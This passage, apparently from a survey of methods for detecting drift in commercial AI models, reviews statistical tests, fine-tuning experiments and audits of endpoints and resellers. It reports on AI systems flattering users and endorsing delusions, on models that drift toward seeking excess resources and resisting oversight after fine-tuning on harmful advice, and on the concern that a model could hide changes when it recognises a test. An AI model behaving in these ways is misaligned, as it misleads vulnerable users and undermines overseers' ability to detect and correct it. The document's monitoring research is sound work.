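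The result for code has a simpler explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, GPT-4's success rate was 52% in March and 70% in June.

In drift monitoring, a model's behaviour matters more than its capability. If an assistant stops telling shop owners to consult an accountant, it hardly matters to them that it still could. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about software built on a model, which breaks whether the model has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour. The distinction does matter for repairs, because a customer can often restore a lost behaviour by rewording the prompt. It also matters for choosing questions, because if the right answer is always "yes", the results can't distinguish a skill from a habit of saying yes.

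Formatting differences still cause problems. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 coding prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Login and database functions mostly kept working from one model to the next, but tasks that required a strict data format did not. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra metadata, and some models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only. These are mostly differences between named models, so a customer can test for them before switching.

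Only one of Chishti and colleagues' observations points to a silent change. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they suspect a change in the infrastructure. Their samples are too small to support this. Even with five answers a day, a permutation test would reach the 5% level only if at least four answers failed on the second day after none had failed on the first. They say they set their thresholds by intuition. They also say that the fall from 52% to 10% in 2023 happened without a version change, but Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered separately.

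### Thirty questions in six wordings

In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor listed prompt sensitivity among the hard problems of testing language models. A result may reflect the wording of the question more than the model. One defence is to ask every question in several wordings, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does. Kaplan treats a question set like a laboratory scale. Before relying on a scale, a laboratory weighs the same object twice, then weighs an object of known mass, and works out the smallest difference the scale can detect.

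The test covers traits that safety training is supposed to instil. On self-interest, it checks whether the model turns down options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs, and on oversight, whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. Each trait has 30 questions with six paraphrases each, for a total of 180 probes per trait. An AI judge sorts the answers into categories, and the score is the percentage of acceptable answers, with hedged answers counted as unacceptable. Another 35 clearly harmful requests, without paraphrases, test whether the model refuses.

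The statistical unit is the question, because a model that grabs extra computing power in one wording of a question will probably do so in the other five. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three. At a factor of three, the 180 answers to 30 questions in six wordings carry only as much information as 60 independent ones. To allow for this, the computer draws 30 questions at random from the 30, with repeats allowed, and includes all the paraphrases of each. It computes the difference between the two versions of the model on this draw and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The same applies to a monitor of recommendations, where six ways of asking for accounting software count as one question.

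For the null test, every model answered every probe twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, the number expected by chance. The result is reassuring but not very precise, because a test with a true false alarm rate of 12% would still produce two or fewer alarms in 40 comparisons about one time in eight.

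A monitor of a commercial service also has to account for noise from differences between servers, which two samples from one server do not capture. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on a different server, its self-interest score fell by 2.8 points, and the 95% interval for the change narrowly excluded zero.

### Drift in known doses

To produce a shift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, training them further on a limited set of examples. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such phase. Each training set contained 6,000 medical questions with answers, and the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Other researchers had found that training on bad medical advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, so Kaplan could look for the effect in non-medical questions.

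The baseline was the model fine-tuned only on correct advice, because fine-tuning changes a model whatever the content. After training on correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. If the baseline had been the original model, that drop would have been wrongly attributed to the harmful answers.

Kaplan measures sensitivity as the smallest shift the test detects with 80% power at the 5% significance level, which equals 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen with reasoning on, the smallest reliably detectable shift in self-interest was about 3 percentage points. It was 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off and 8 to 11 points for Llama. For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points.

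Qwen's advantage comes from its high starting rate of acceptable answers, about 95% with reasoning on. A rate that close to 100% varies little from sample to sample (p(1 − p) is about 0.05 at 95%, against 0.23 at Llama's 63%). But questions that a model nearly always gets right are poor at showing that one version is worse than another, because both versions score near 100%. Kaplan recommends writing questions with starting rates well away from 0% and 100%, even though this requires more of them. Detecting a 5-point shift in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions per trait instead of 30.

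To find out where the noise came from, Kaplan had the judge label 600 answers a second time, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge's inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Even at 16%, a perfectly consistent judge would shrink the standard error by only about 8%, while doubling the number of questions would shrink it by 29%. A monitor with a limited budget should therefore usually spend it on more questions. (One-token tests of endpoints, the subject of the next section, are much cheaper and need no judge.)

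Each trait needs its own score. In a preliminary run with seven traits, training on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the self-interest score by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions for the main experiments, where the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher selects a trait for its large effect, so anyone who repeats a test after an alert should expect a smaller change the second time.

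### What "no change" can hide

A monitor that raises no alert may have found a stable model, or it may have asked too few questions. Kaplan distinguishes these cases by taking the 90% confidence interval of the difference and reporting the smallest range around zero that contains it. (A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so it amounts to one test against a large fall and one against a large rise, each at the 5% level.)

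Two of the null results differ in how large a change they rule out. Qwen with reasoning on, after training on 75% harmful answers, shifted by −1.2 points with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so any shift is probably smaller than 3 points. With reasoning off, after training on 25% harmful answers, it shifted by −4.7 points with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3, so a fall of 9 points would be compatible with the data. For a business that relies on the model for a vendor list or a safety warning, knowing how large the change could be is far more useful than knowing whether it was statistically significant.

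### How reasoning hid the drift

The narrow bound for the model trained on 75% harmful answers holds only when the model reasons before answering. Kaplan turned off reasoning in the same fine-tuned models and repeated the questions. The table shows the shift in acceptable self-interest answers, relative to the model trained on correct advice, and the share of new medical questions that received harmful answers.

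| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the self-interest answers showed no detectable change until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the shift grew steadily as the share of harmful answers rose, and measurements of the model's internal activations also moved steadily. The training had therefore changed the model well before the change appeared in its reasoned answers.

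A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment on the model trained on 75% harmful answers, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the shift from 21 points to 5, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning short. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the shift, though that result is less certain. The model apparently wasn't planning harmful answers in its reasoning and then concealing them, since unacceptable reasoning preceded an acceptable answer in under 2% of cases. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that with reasoning, its original safety training can take effect again.

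A provider can change the reasoning setting overnight, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default in Claude Code in March 2026. A monitor should record the setting with every answer and, where the endpoint allows it, keep one baseline with reasoning on and another with it off. It should also count the requests that get no answer. The unmodified Qwen almost never used up its limit of 8,000 tokens before answering, but after fine-tuning on correct advice, it did so at least once on 30% of the probes. Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again, which probably hid part of the drift, because answers with the longest reasoning seemed to drift more.

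It is not known how far these results apply to commercial models. Both of Kaplan's models are tiny by current standards, and most doses were tested in only one training run. Deliberately shifting a model with 6,000 medical answers is also not much like a provider's update, which may change the weights, the system prompt and the filters at once. The 90% figure in particular could be quite different in a larger model. The procedure is easier to apply to other models than the numbers are, because anyone can run a null test or report a bound on a service without seeing its internals.

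### When a judge's errors cancel

An AI judge that makes mistakes can still measure change. Suppose the judge has to detect whether an answer advises consulting an accountant. Let p be the true share of answers with the advice, s the share of those answers that the judge recognises, and f the share of the other answers in which it wrongly sees the advice. The judge then reports

measured share = f + (s − f) × p

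and if s and f stay the same, the difference between two dates is

measured change = (s − f) × (p₂ − p₁)

The constant f drops out, so an unchanged model shows no change on average, however biased the judge. A real change keeps its direction as long as the judge does better than guessing, but it shrinks. The judge Kaplan used for medical advice flagged 77% of answers known to be harmful and none of the correct ones. With that judge, a true rise in harmful answers from 20% to 50% would appear as a rise from 15.4% to 38.5%, or 23 points instead of 30. (Correcting measured rates for such errors comes up again with medical disclaimers.)

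Kaplan concludes that a judge need not be more capable than the model it labels, provided its errors are the same before and after. That condition can fail even if the judge is unchanged, because its errors depend on how the answers are worded. Suppose 85% of answers advise seeing an accountant both before and after an update, but the new version phrases the advice more casually ("worth running past whoever does your books"). If the judge detects the advice in 95% of the old answers that contain it and 70% of the new ones, the measured share falls from 81% to 60%, even though the true share has not changed. A null test cannot detect this error, because both of its samples come from the same version. The remedy is for people to label some answers from each version and check whether the judge's error rates have changed.

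Kaplan's data contain a mild example of this problem. The judge had to assign every answer to a category, including answers that were based on a misunderstanding of the question and took no position. When Kaplan excluded these answers, the main results held, but three marginal ones were no longer statistically significant, including the apparent difference between servers.

A judge will miss a change that it cannot recognise, that no question covers, or that the model doesn't show when it recognises a test. Two AI judges gave Kaplan's probes an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they seemed like tests. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted at least as much as answers to the others. This is some evidence that such questions can reveal accidental drift, but little evidence that they would reveal a change the model hides on purpose.

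### The same name at two dates, and in two interfaces

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a much larger change in a commercial service. They used 14 opening messages from people who seemed manic, believed in conspiracies or had grand theories, and had another model play the user for 20 turns. They scored ChatGPT's replies for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

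For the model name gpt-5-chat-latest, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about tenfold in mid-August 2025. In early October, helpful behaviour was ahead by a similar order of magnitude. The same dated snapshot of GPT-5 judged the conversations both times. The equivalent name for GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a fault in the test setup is an unlikely explanation. There were only fourteen conversations, and nobody repeated the test on the same day to measure the noise, but chance is unlikely to produce a reversal this large. The exact ratio is less certain, because human graders, who scored only the October conversations, put helpful behaviour ahead by about 2.6 to 1. OpenAI's documentation says the name points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so customers could expect changes but couldn't tell from the name when one had happened.

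Kirgis and colleagues also compared the programming interface, through which most researchers test models, with the ChatGPT website that ordinary users see. Research assistants pasted the messages into the website by hand. The figures are the human graders' average scores per reply in October, weighted by strength:

| Model and behaviour | Programming interface | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 |
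| GPT-4o, helpful | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, harmful | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| GPT-5, helpful | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website as through the programming interface, while GPT-5 suggested it less often on the website than through the interface. Because the gap reversed between the two models, no fixed correction can convert programming-interface results into website results. A monitor meant to protect consumers therefore has to sample the consumer product at least occasionally, as the Claude Code faults of 2026 also showed, even though doing so is slower and harder to automate.

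The same issue arose with a test of election information before the US midterms of November 2026. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good has been asking seven chatbots and search assistants voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

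An Anthropic spokesperson objected that part of the test had used the programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers in both interfaces and found them comparable. Meta raised a similar objection in 2024, when another study found frequent errors about voting. It told CBS News (*AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*) that the testers had used a model for developers, and that its consumer product mostly referred the same questions to official sources.

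NPR does not give the number of answers, so readers can't tell how large a difference "comparable" rules out. If the nonprofit had compared 100 answers from each interface, with about a third of them wrong, it would have had 80% power only to detect gaps of roughly 19 percentage points or more. It could easily have missed the effect of safeguards that cut the error rate from 33% to 20%.

NPR gives figures only for October, so they can serve as a baseline but do not yet show drift. A later round could check Microsoft's statement that it has improved Copilot's election answers. If the error rate fell from 25% to 15%, about 250 answers from each round would be enough to detect the drop. The questions could stay the same, but the answer key would need updating because election dates and registration deadlines change. An unchanged model can give the same answer in both rounds and be right in the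 first but wrong in the second. If only accuracy were tracked, this would look like a change in the model.

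## One-token tests of commercial endpoints

A graded question set can show how a model's answers have changed, but it costs too much to run every hour on many endpoints. DailyBench, a public project by Jacob Phillips, ran part of a standard benchmark on five models four times a day. The project ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). At that rate of $1 per model per day, monitoring 189 endpoints would cost about $69,000 a year.

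Researchers have cut this cost by testing only whether an endpoint's output distribution has changed, without grading the outputs. The cheapest of these tests need a single token per request.

### Comparing samples of whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether companies that host Meta's open Llama models really serve the weights that Meta published. They collected one sample of answers from the published weights and another from each commercial endpoint. To compare the samples they used a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two answers are. Theirs counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The distance between two samples is then

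distance = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose the published weights produce "Try vendor A first" and "Try vendor A today" for a prompt, and the endpoint produces "Try vendor B first" and "Use vendor B first". The two answers in each sample agree at three word positions. Across the samples, the four pairs agree at 3, 2, 2 and 1 positions, or 2 on average. The distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. If both samples came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the samples, as in the permutation test described earlier, shows how large a distance chance can produce.

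Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages as prompts and limited answers to 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run. Watermarking biases the choice of words so that the provider can recognise its own text. Using only the answers to the Wikipedia prompts, the test also detected fine-tuning on computer code, which suggests that training on one subject changes a model's output on others.

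In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints at nine companies and flagged 11, including all of Perplexity's. The output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. No audit cost more than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses the connection, and its code and data are public. Providers have long since replaced these models, so the audit is mainly early evidence that one model name could refer to noticeably different systems. It did not measure drift, but the same test would do so if it compared samples taken from one endpoint on different dates.

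The kernel test counts matching character positions, so one missing space at the start of an answer can make it flag an endpoint. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face's endpoint for a Mistral model left out that space in every answer, which moved every character by one position. The test flagged the endpoint in 100% of trials. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, it flagged the endpoint in 21%.

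Their own rank-based uniformity test is less sensitive to such details, but it requires the tester to run a copy of the model locally. The tester sends each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once and to the local copy 100 times. The tester then uses the local copy to find the rank of each token in an answer among the possible tokens, and averages the logarithms of these ranks to score the answer. For each prompt, the tester finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores. Across the 100 prompts, these positions spread evenly from lowest to highest if the endpoint serves the same model, and cluster if it serves a different one.

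The prompts come from real conversations and each is sent only once, so a provider would struggle to recognise them as a test. On two live endpoints for a small Llama model, the rank test and the kernel test both reported a difference in more than 94% of trials. But for two of three models, the rank test could not distinguish the original from a version quantised to 8 bits, which it flagged about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate.

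### The log probabilities after a single "x"

Chauvin and colleagues shortened the test prompt to one letter, "x". They ask for one token of output and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens, which some endpoints return with the text. The token the endpoint picks hardly matters. An update to a model's weights usually changes nearly all of them, so the probabilities shift a little even after a meaningless prompt.

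The log probabilities also fluctuate when nothing has changed, for the reasons that Thinking Machines described, so a monitor cannot simply check whether two responses are identical. Chauvin and colleagues average each token's log probability over several requests and compare the averages:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

Here aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first sample, bᵢ is its average in the second, and m is the number of different tokens that appeared in either sample. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −2.00 and −3.00 in the first sample, and −0.62, −1.90 and −3.02 in the second. Then S = (0.12 + 0.10 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.08. A permutation test shows whether 0.08 is large compared with the endpoint's usual variation. With ten responses in each sample, there are 184,756 ways to divide the twenty responses into two groups of ten, so the test can detect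 even a very small shift if the endpoint's log probabilities usually vary little.

Endpoints list only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token near the bottom can drop off the list from one request to the next. When it does, Chauvin and colleagues give it the lowest value on the list, since its true value cannot be higher.

The TinyChange benchmark was built to measure how small a change the method can detect. It makes 58 slightly altered variants of each model. Some are fine-tuned on ordinary conversations for between 1 and 512 steps, some have a fraction of their weights removed, and others have random noise added to every weight. Five open models with up to 8 billion weights gave 290 variants. The results below use the AUC, which is the probability that comparing the original with an altered variant gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect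 test gives 1.

| Method | What it sends | AUC on TinyChange | Cost per year, sampling every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark | 100 multiple-choice questions on algebra | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with answers of 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking clearly outperformed Model Equality Testing. Its lead over the small benchmark of algebra questions is less certain, because the 95% intervals for AUC overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). An overall AUC also depends on how many very small changes a benchmark includes, and TinyChange includes many. Log probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed about one in sixteen to be removed and Model Equality Testing about half. All three methods had difficulty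 detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added numbers. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The costs assume that each prompt is sent once an hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Each test in the benchmark compares ten responses with ten others, so $0.14 a year pays for a new sample of ten every ten hours. A new sample every hour would cost about $1.40 a year. At these prices, access is usually a bigger constraint than cost. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered (23%) returned log probabilities.

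### More than four months on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025, and collected over 1.7 million responses. They had no way of knowing when an endpoint had really changed, so they chose a strict rule. Every hour they computed S between two adjacent windows of 24 responses, and they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average. The first condition requires the listed tokens' probabilities to have moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule is far less sensitive than the TinyChange results would suggest. The second prevents false reports of change from naturally noisy endpoints.

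The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Two of them were probably counted twice, because they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Observation totaled 42.8 endpoint-years, so the rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chauvin and colleagues find this notable because users might expect such models to be more stable. Most of the endpoints served open models, which explains part of the gap, but open models also changed more often. If the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure are counted as closed, open models changed about 1.1 times per endpoint per year and closed models about 0.3 times. The ratio is very rough because there were only three changes to closed models. Open models probably changed more often because many companies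 host the same ones and compete on price, so the companies have a reason to keep adjusting how they run them.

One-token tests of nineteen OpenAI endpoints showed no change in 6.9 endpoint-years. Ristea and Mavroudis counted dozens to hundreds of backend fingerprints per OpenAI model within two months of 2026. The periods differ, but both results would make sense if most configurations gave nearly the same output, or if the service spread requests over many configurations at once, making their differences part of the baseline noise.

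In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks AI and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from a provider, the field run's false alarm rate and the number of changes it missed remain unknown.

Providers can also restrict or remove access without warning. On the afternoon of 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for requests made through OpenRouter, but not for those made through its own interface. By the same calculation as before, this raises the yearly cost of sending "x" every hour from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap. The method no longer works at all if an endpoint stops returning log probabilities.

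### Prompts balanced between two tokens

Three quarters of the endpoints on OpenRouter return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for these endpoints. The test uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token, and sends them at temperature 0.

Temperature 0 normally hides a shift until the leading token loses its lead, but a border input has no lead to lose. If d is the difference between the log probabilities of tokens A and B, and T is the temperature, A's share of the two is

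share of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

The table shows what happens when a minor update raises d by 0.02.

| Temperature | A and B tied before the update | A ahead by 1 before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 73.1% → 73.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 55.0% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88.1% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, detecting a shift from 50% to 50.5% would take more than 150,000 answers from each period. At 0.01, the same change in the model is obvious after a few dozen answers. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches 0, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, for almost any direction in which the weights might move. If one token leads, the ratio falls to zero.

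Two tokens can tie exactly because computers store the model's scores with few digits, although in theory this should almost never happen. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding differences between batches can change which one scores higher. This random variation is a problem for other monitors, but it makes border inputs easy to recognise, because they are the prompts that get different answers at temperature 0.

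The search therefore requires no knowledge of the model. The monitor sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If a prompt's answers are split evenly between two tokens, three requests reveal both with 75% probability. The monitor then sends each of these border inputs 50 more times to record its baseline. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues used five border inputs per endpoint and sent each one three times per check.

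Suppose the baseline answers to all five prompts are split evenly between "The" and "A". In a new check with three requests per prompt, the answers to each prompt can split 2–1, which differs from the baseline shares by about 17 percentage points, or be identical, which differs by 50 points. If nothing has changed, a given prompt returns three identical answers a quarter of the time, so that result from a single prompt is poor evidence of a change. All five prompts do so only once in 4⁵ = 1,024 checks on average. If an update has broken all five ties, every prompt returns three identical answers at every check. A monitor that raises an alert when the average difference reaches 50 points would detect the change at the next check, but would also raise a false alarm about once in 1,024 checks. With hourly checks, that is eight or nine false alarms a year on each endpoint, so repeated checks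 need methods for accumulating evidence (the subject of the next section).

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. That price covers 15 requests an hour, so it isn't directly comparable with the $0.14 for a single "x". At the same price, the best other text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61. It reached 0.88 at $67 a year. Border inputs detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

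For the field test, the team looked for border inputs on 93 commercial endpoints, found at least one on 53 of them, and sampled those 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the average difference stayed below 50 points for at least four days and then above 50 for at least four days. This rule could miss a fault as short as the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began to withdraw after three or four days.

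Chauvin and colleagues found eight changes. One matches the public changelog of Together AI, which on 29 January 2026 redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. They suggest that two changes to a DeepSeek model served by other companies may be related to a similar Together redirect six days earlier, but this is a guess. The confirmed case shows that the method works on a live service, though a complete change of model is the easiest kind to detect, and Together disclosed this one publicly.

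Eight changes in 23 days on 53 endpoints correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier field run. The two runs used different endpoints and alert rules, so the higher rate is not evidence that providers now change their models more often.

A later search found border inputs on 102 of 131 inexpensive endpoints. The result depends on the host as well as the model. In the earlier search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens of border inputs on Anthropic's own endpoint and none on Amazon Bedrock after almost 15,000 requests. The method is harder to use on models that reason before answering, because their first token belongs to the reasoning. The monitor has to turn reasoning off or read the reasoning text, and the method could not be used on two endpoints that hid that text. This is a serious restriction because many of the strongest commercial models reason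 by default.

### Resellers that serve a different model

Some services resell access to well-known models, often at a discount or in countries where the developers do not offer it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services whose addresses appear in the code of 187 research papers. Anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three services, or 24 endpoints. Their main tool sends diagnostic prompts to an endpoint and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

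On 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model, and three more matched it only loosely. At two services, the endpoint advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The real error rate may be higher, since the trial covered only three kinds of substitution. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was also a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, which a reseller trying to save money has little reason to serve. Zhang and colleagues say that a mismatch supports the suspicion of substitution but does not prove it or establish intent.

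Their most useful result for drift monitoring is that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed an identity check at all three services but answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% on Google's own endpoint. The cause is unknown. Model Equality Testing found no difference on competition mathematics problems at any of the three services, but found one at all three on two sets of harmful requests. A buyer who checked only the model's identity, or only its answers to mathematics problems, would have accepted an endpoint that got most medical questions wrong.

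Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, brought the price of such an audit down to between $0.003 and $0.048 for four current models, among them Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have lasting preferences in such choices, and the preferences differ from one model to the next. The audit consists of five questions with 50 answers each. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint and yields a p-value. Miao and colleagues then combine the five p-values:

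t = average of tan[π(0.5 − p)] over the five questions

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(t) / π

If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.001, t is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. A plain average of the five p-values would be 0.40, which would hide the difference between the two models on the fifth question.

The test was tried on all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four models with cost figures, it made the right decision in more than 99.5% of cases. In simulations, it also identified the substitute almost every time if the substitute was among the candidates. If a reseller sent half the requests to a cheaper model, the estimate of that share was typically off by about six percentage points.

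The team worked only under controlled conditions and did not audit any live reseller. The test also reacts to harmless differences in settings. It rejected the genuine DeepSeek Flash in 99 to 100% of audits when the model was asked to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format. That would be a false alarm for someone accusing a reseller of fraud, but a customer monitoring an endpoint for drift would probably want to know that somebody had added an instruction.

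### From an alarm to a changed answer

Customers cannot tell from any of these tests what an alarm means, because new chips, an extra line in the system prompt and a cheaper model can all move the same statistic. One of the 37 suspected changes in the first field run was probably superficial, because the listed tokens looked different afterwards while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any lasting change that affects output, since it can make research impossible to reproduce. That is reasonable for research, but an alarm about a small numerical change is of no use to a shop owner choosing accounting software.

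The size of the statistic is only a rough guide to the practical effect of a difference between endpoints. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on programming tasks, the distance between the endpoints' answers accounted for 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. Some pairs gave very different answers but had similar accuracy, because both endpoints were nearly always wrong in different ways.

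A test that finds no change is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. The assistant in the accounting example searches the web before it answers, but the letter "x" prompts no search. If a review site disappears from the search index, every citation of it can vanish while the log probabilities stay the same, so citations need separate measurements, which are described later. A test request from a fresh account carries no user memory, so it can't detect a change confined to one person's stored notes. Nor can it detect a new filter that acts only on questions about medicines. Changes to the weights are easier to detect because they spread to unrelated prompts, as the code-trained model in the Wikipedia test showed, but a narrow LoRA update may be too small to detect.

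The tests can also miss faults that affect few requests. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. A monitor that sends 24 requests a day would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and one odd response among 24 barely changes an average. A provider that recognised the test requests could also send them to an unchanged copy of the old model.

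Even so, one-token tests are cheap enough to use as a trigger for more expensive ones. Suppose that after an alarm, a business collects 385 new answers to the accounting question, enough to detect a vendor's fall from 50% to 40% of answers if the business already has as many older ones. At 500 tokens per answer and $12 per million tokens, this costs about $2.30 before any search fees, as much as sending "x" every hour for sixteen years. A business can afford that after every alarm but not every hour. It also has to ask the accounting question on a regular schedule, even without an alarm, because a change in the search index will never trigger one.

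## Checking continuously without a flood of false alarms

A monitor that tests an unchanged endpoint every hour at the 5% level will raise about 438 false alarms a year (5% of 8,760 tests). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after k tests is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which passes 50% at the fourteenth hour and 70% by the end of the first day.

Tests that share most of their data have the same problem. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluates what it describes as standard industry practice, recomputing a test on a rolling window each time a new observation arrives. On simulated streams of about 240 observations in which nothing changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of cases on one dataset and 67% on another.

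A stricter threshold can keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of hourly tests below 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test needs a p-value below 0.0000057. But a permutation test would need about 175,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. The monitor would also judge each hour separately, so it could miss a shift too small to stand out in any single hour, even if it lasted for months. To detect such a shift, the monitor has to add up the evidence over time, using a rule that stays valid however often someone checks the results.

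### How evidence adds up

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like the payout from a one-dollar bet at fair odds. A gambler who reinvests everything in a series of fair bets can't expect to make money, so a large fortune suggests that the odds were wrong. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the odds are fair, the chance of the gambler's fortune ever reaching 100 times the first stake is at most 1 in 100. A monitor that raises an alert when its evidence reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often someone checks it.

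For example, a vendor might appear in 10% of answers to the accounting question, and a competitor might want to know if this doubles to 20%. After each answer, the competitor multiplies the evidence by the answer's probability at 20% prevalence divided by its probability at 10%. That factor is 0.20/0.10 = 2 if the answer names the vendor and 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89 if it doesn't. While the prevalence is still 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the bet is fair.

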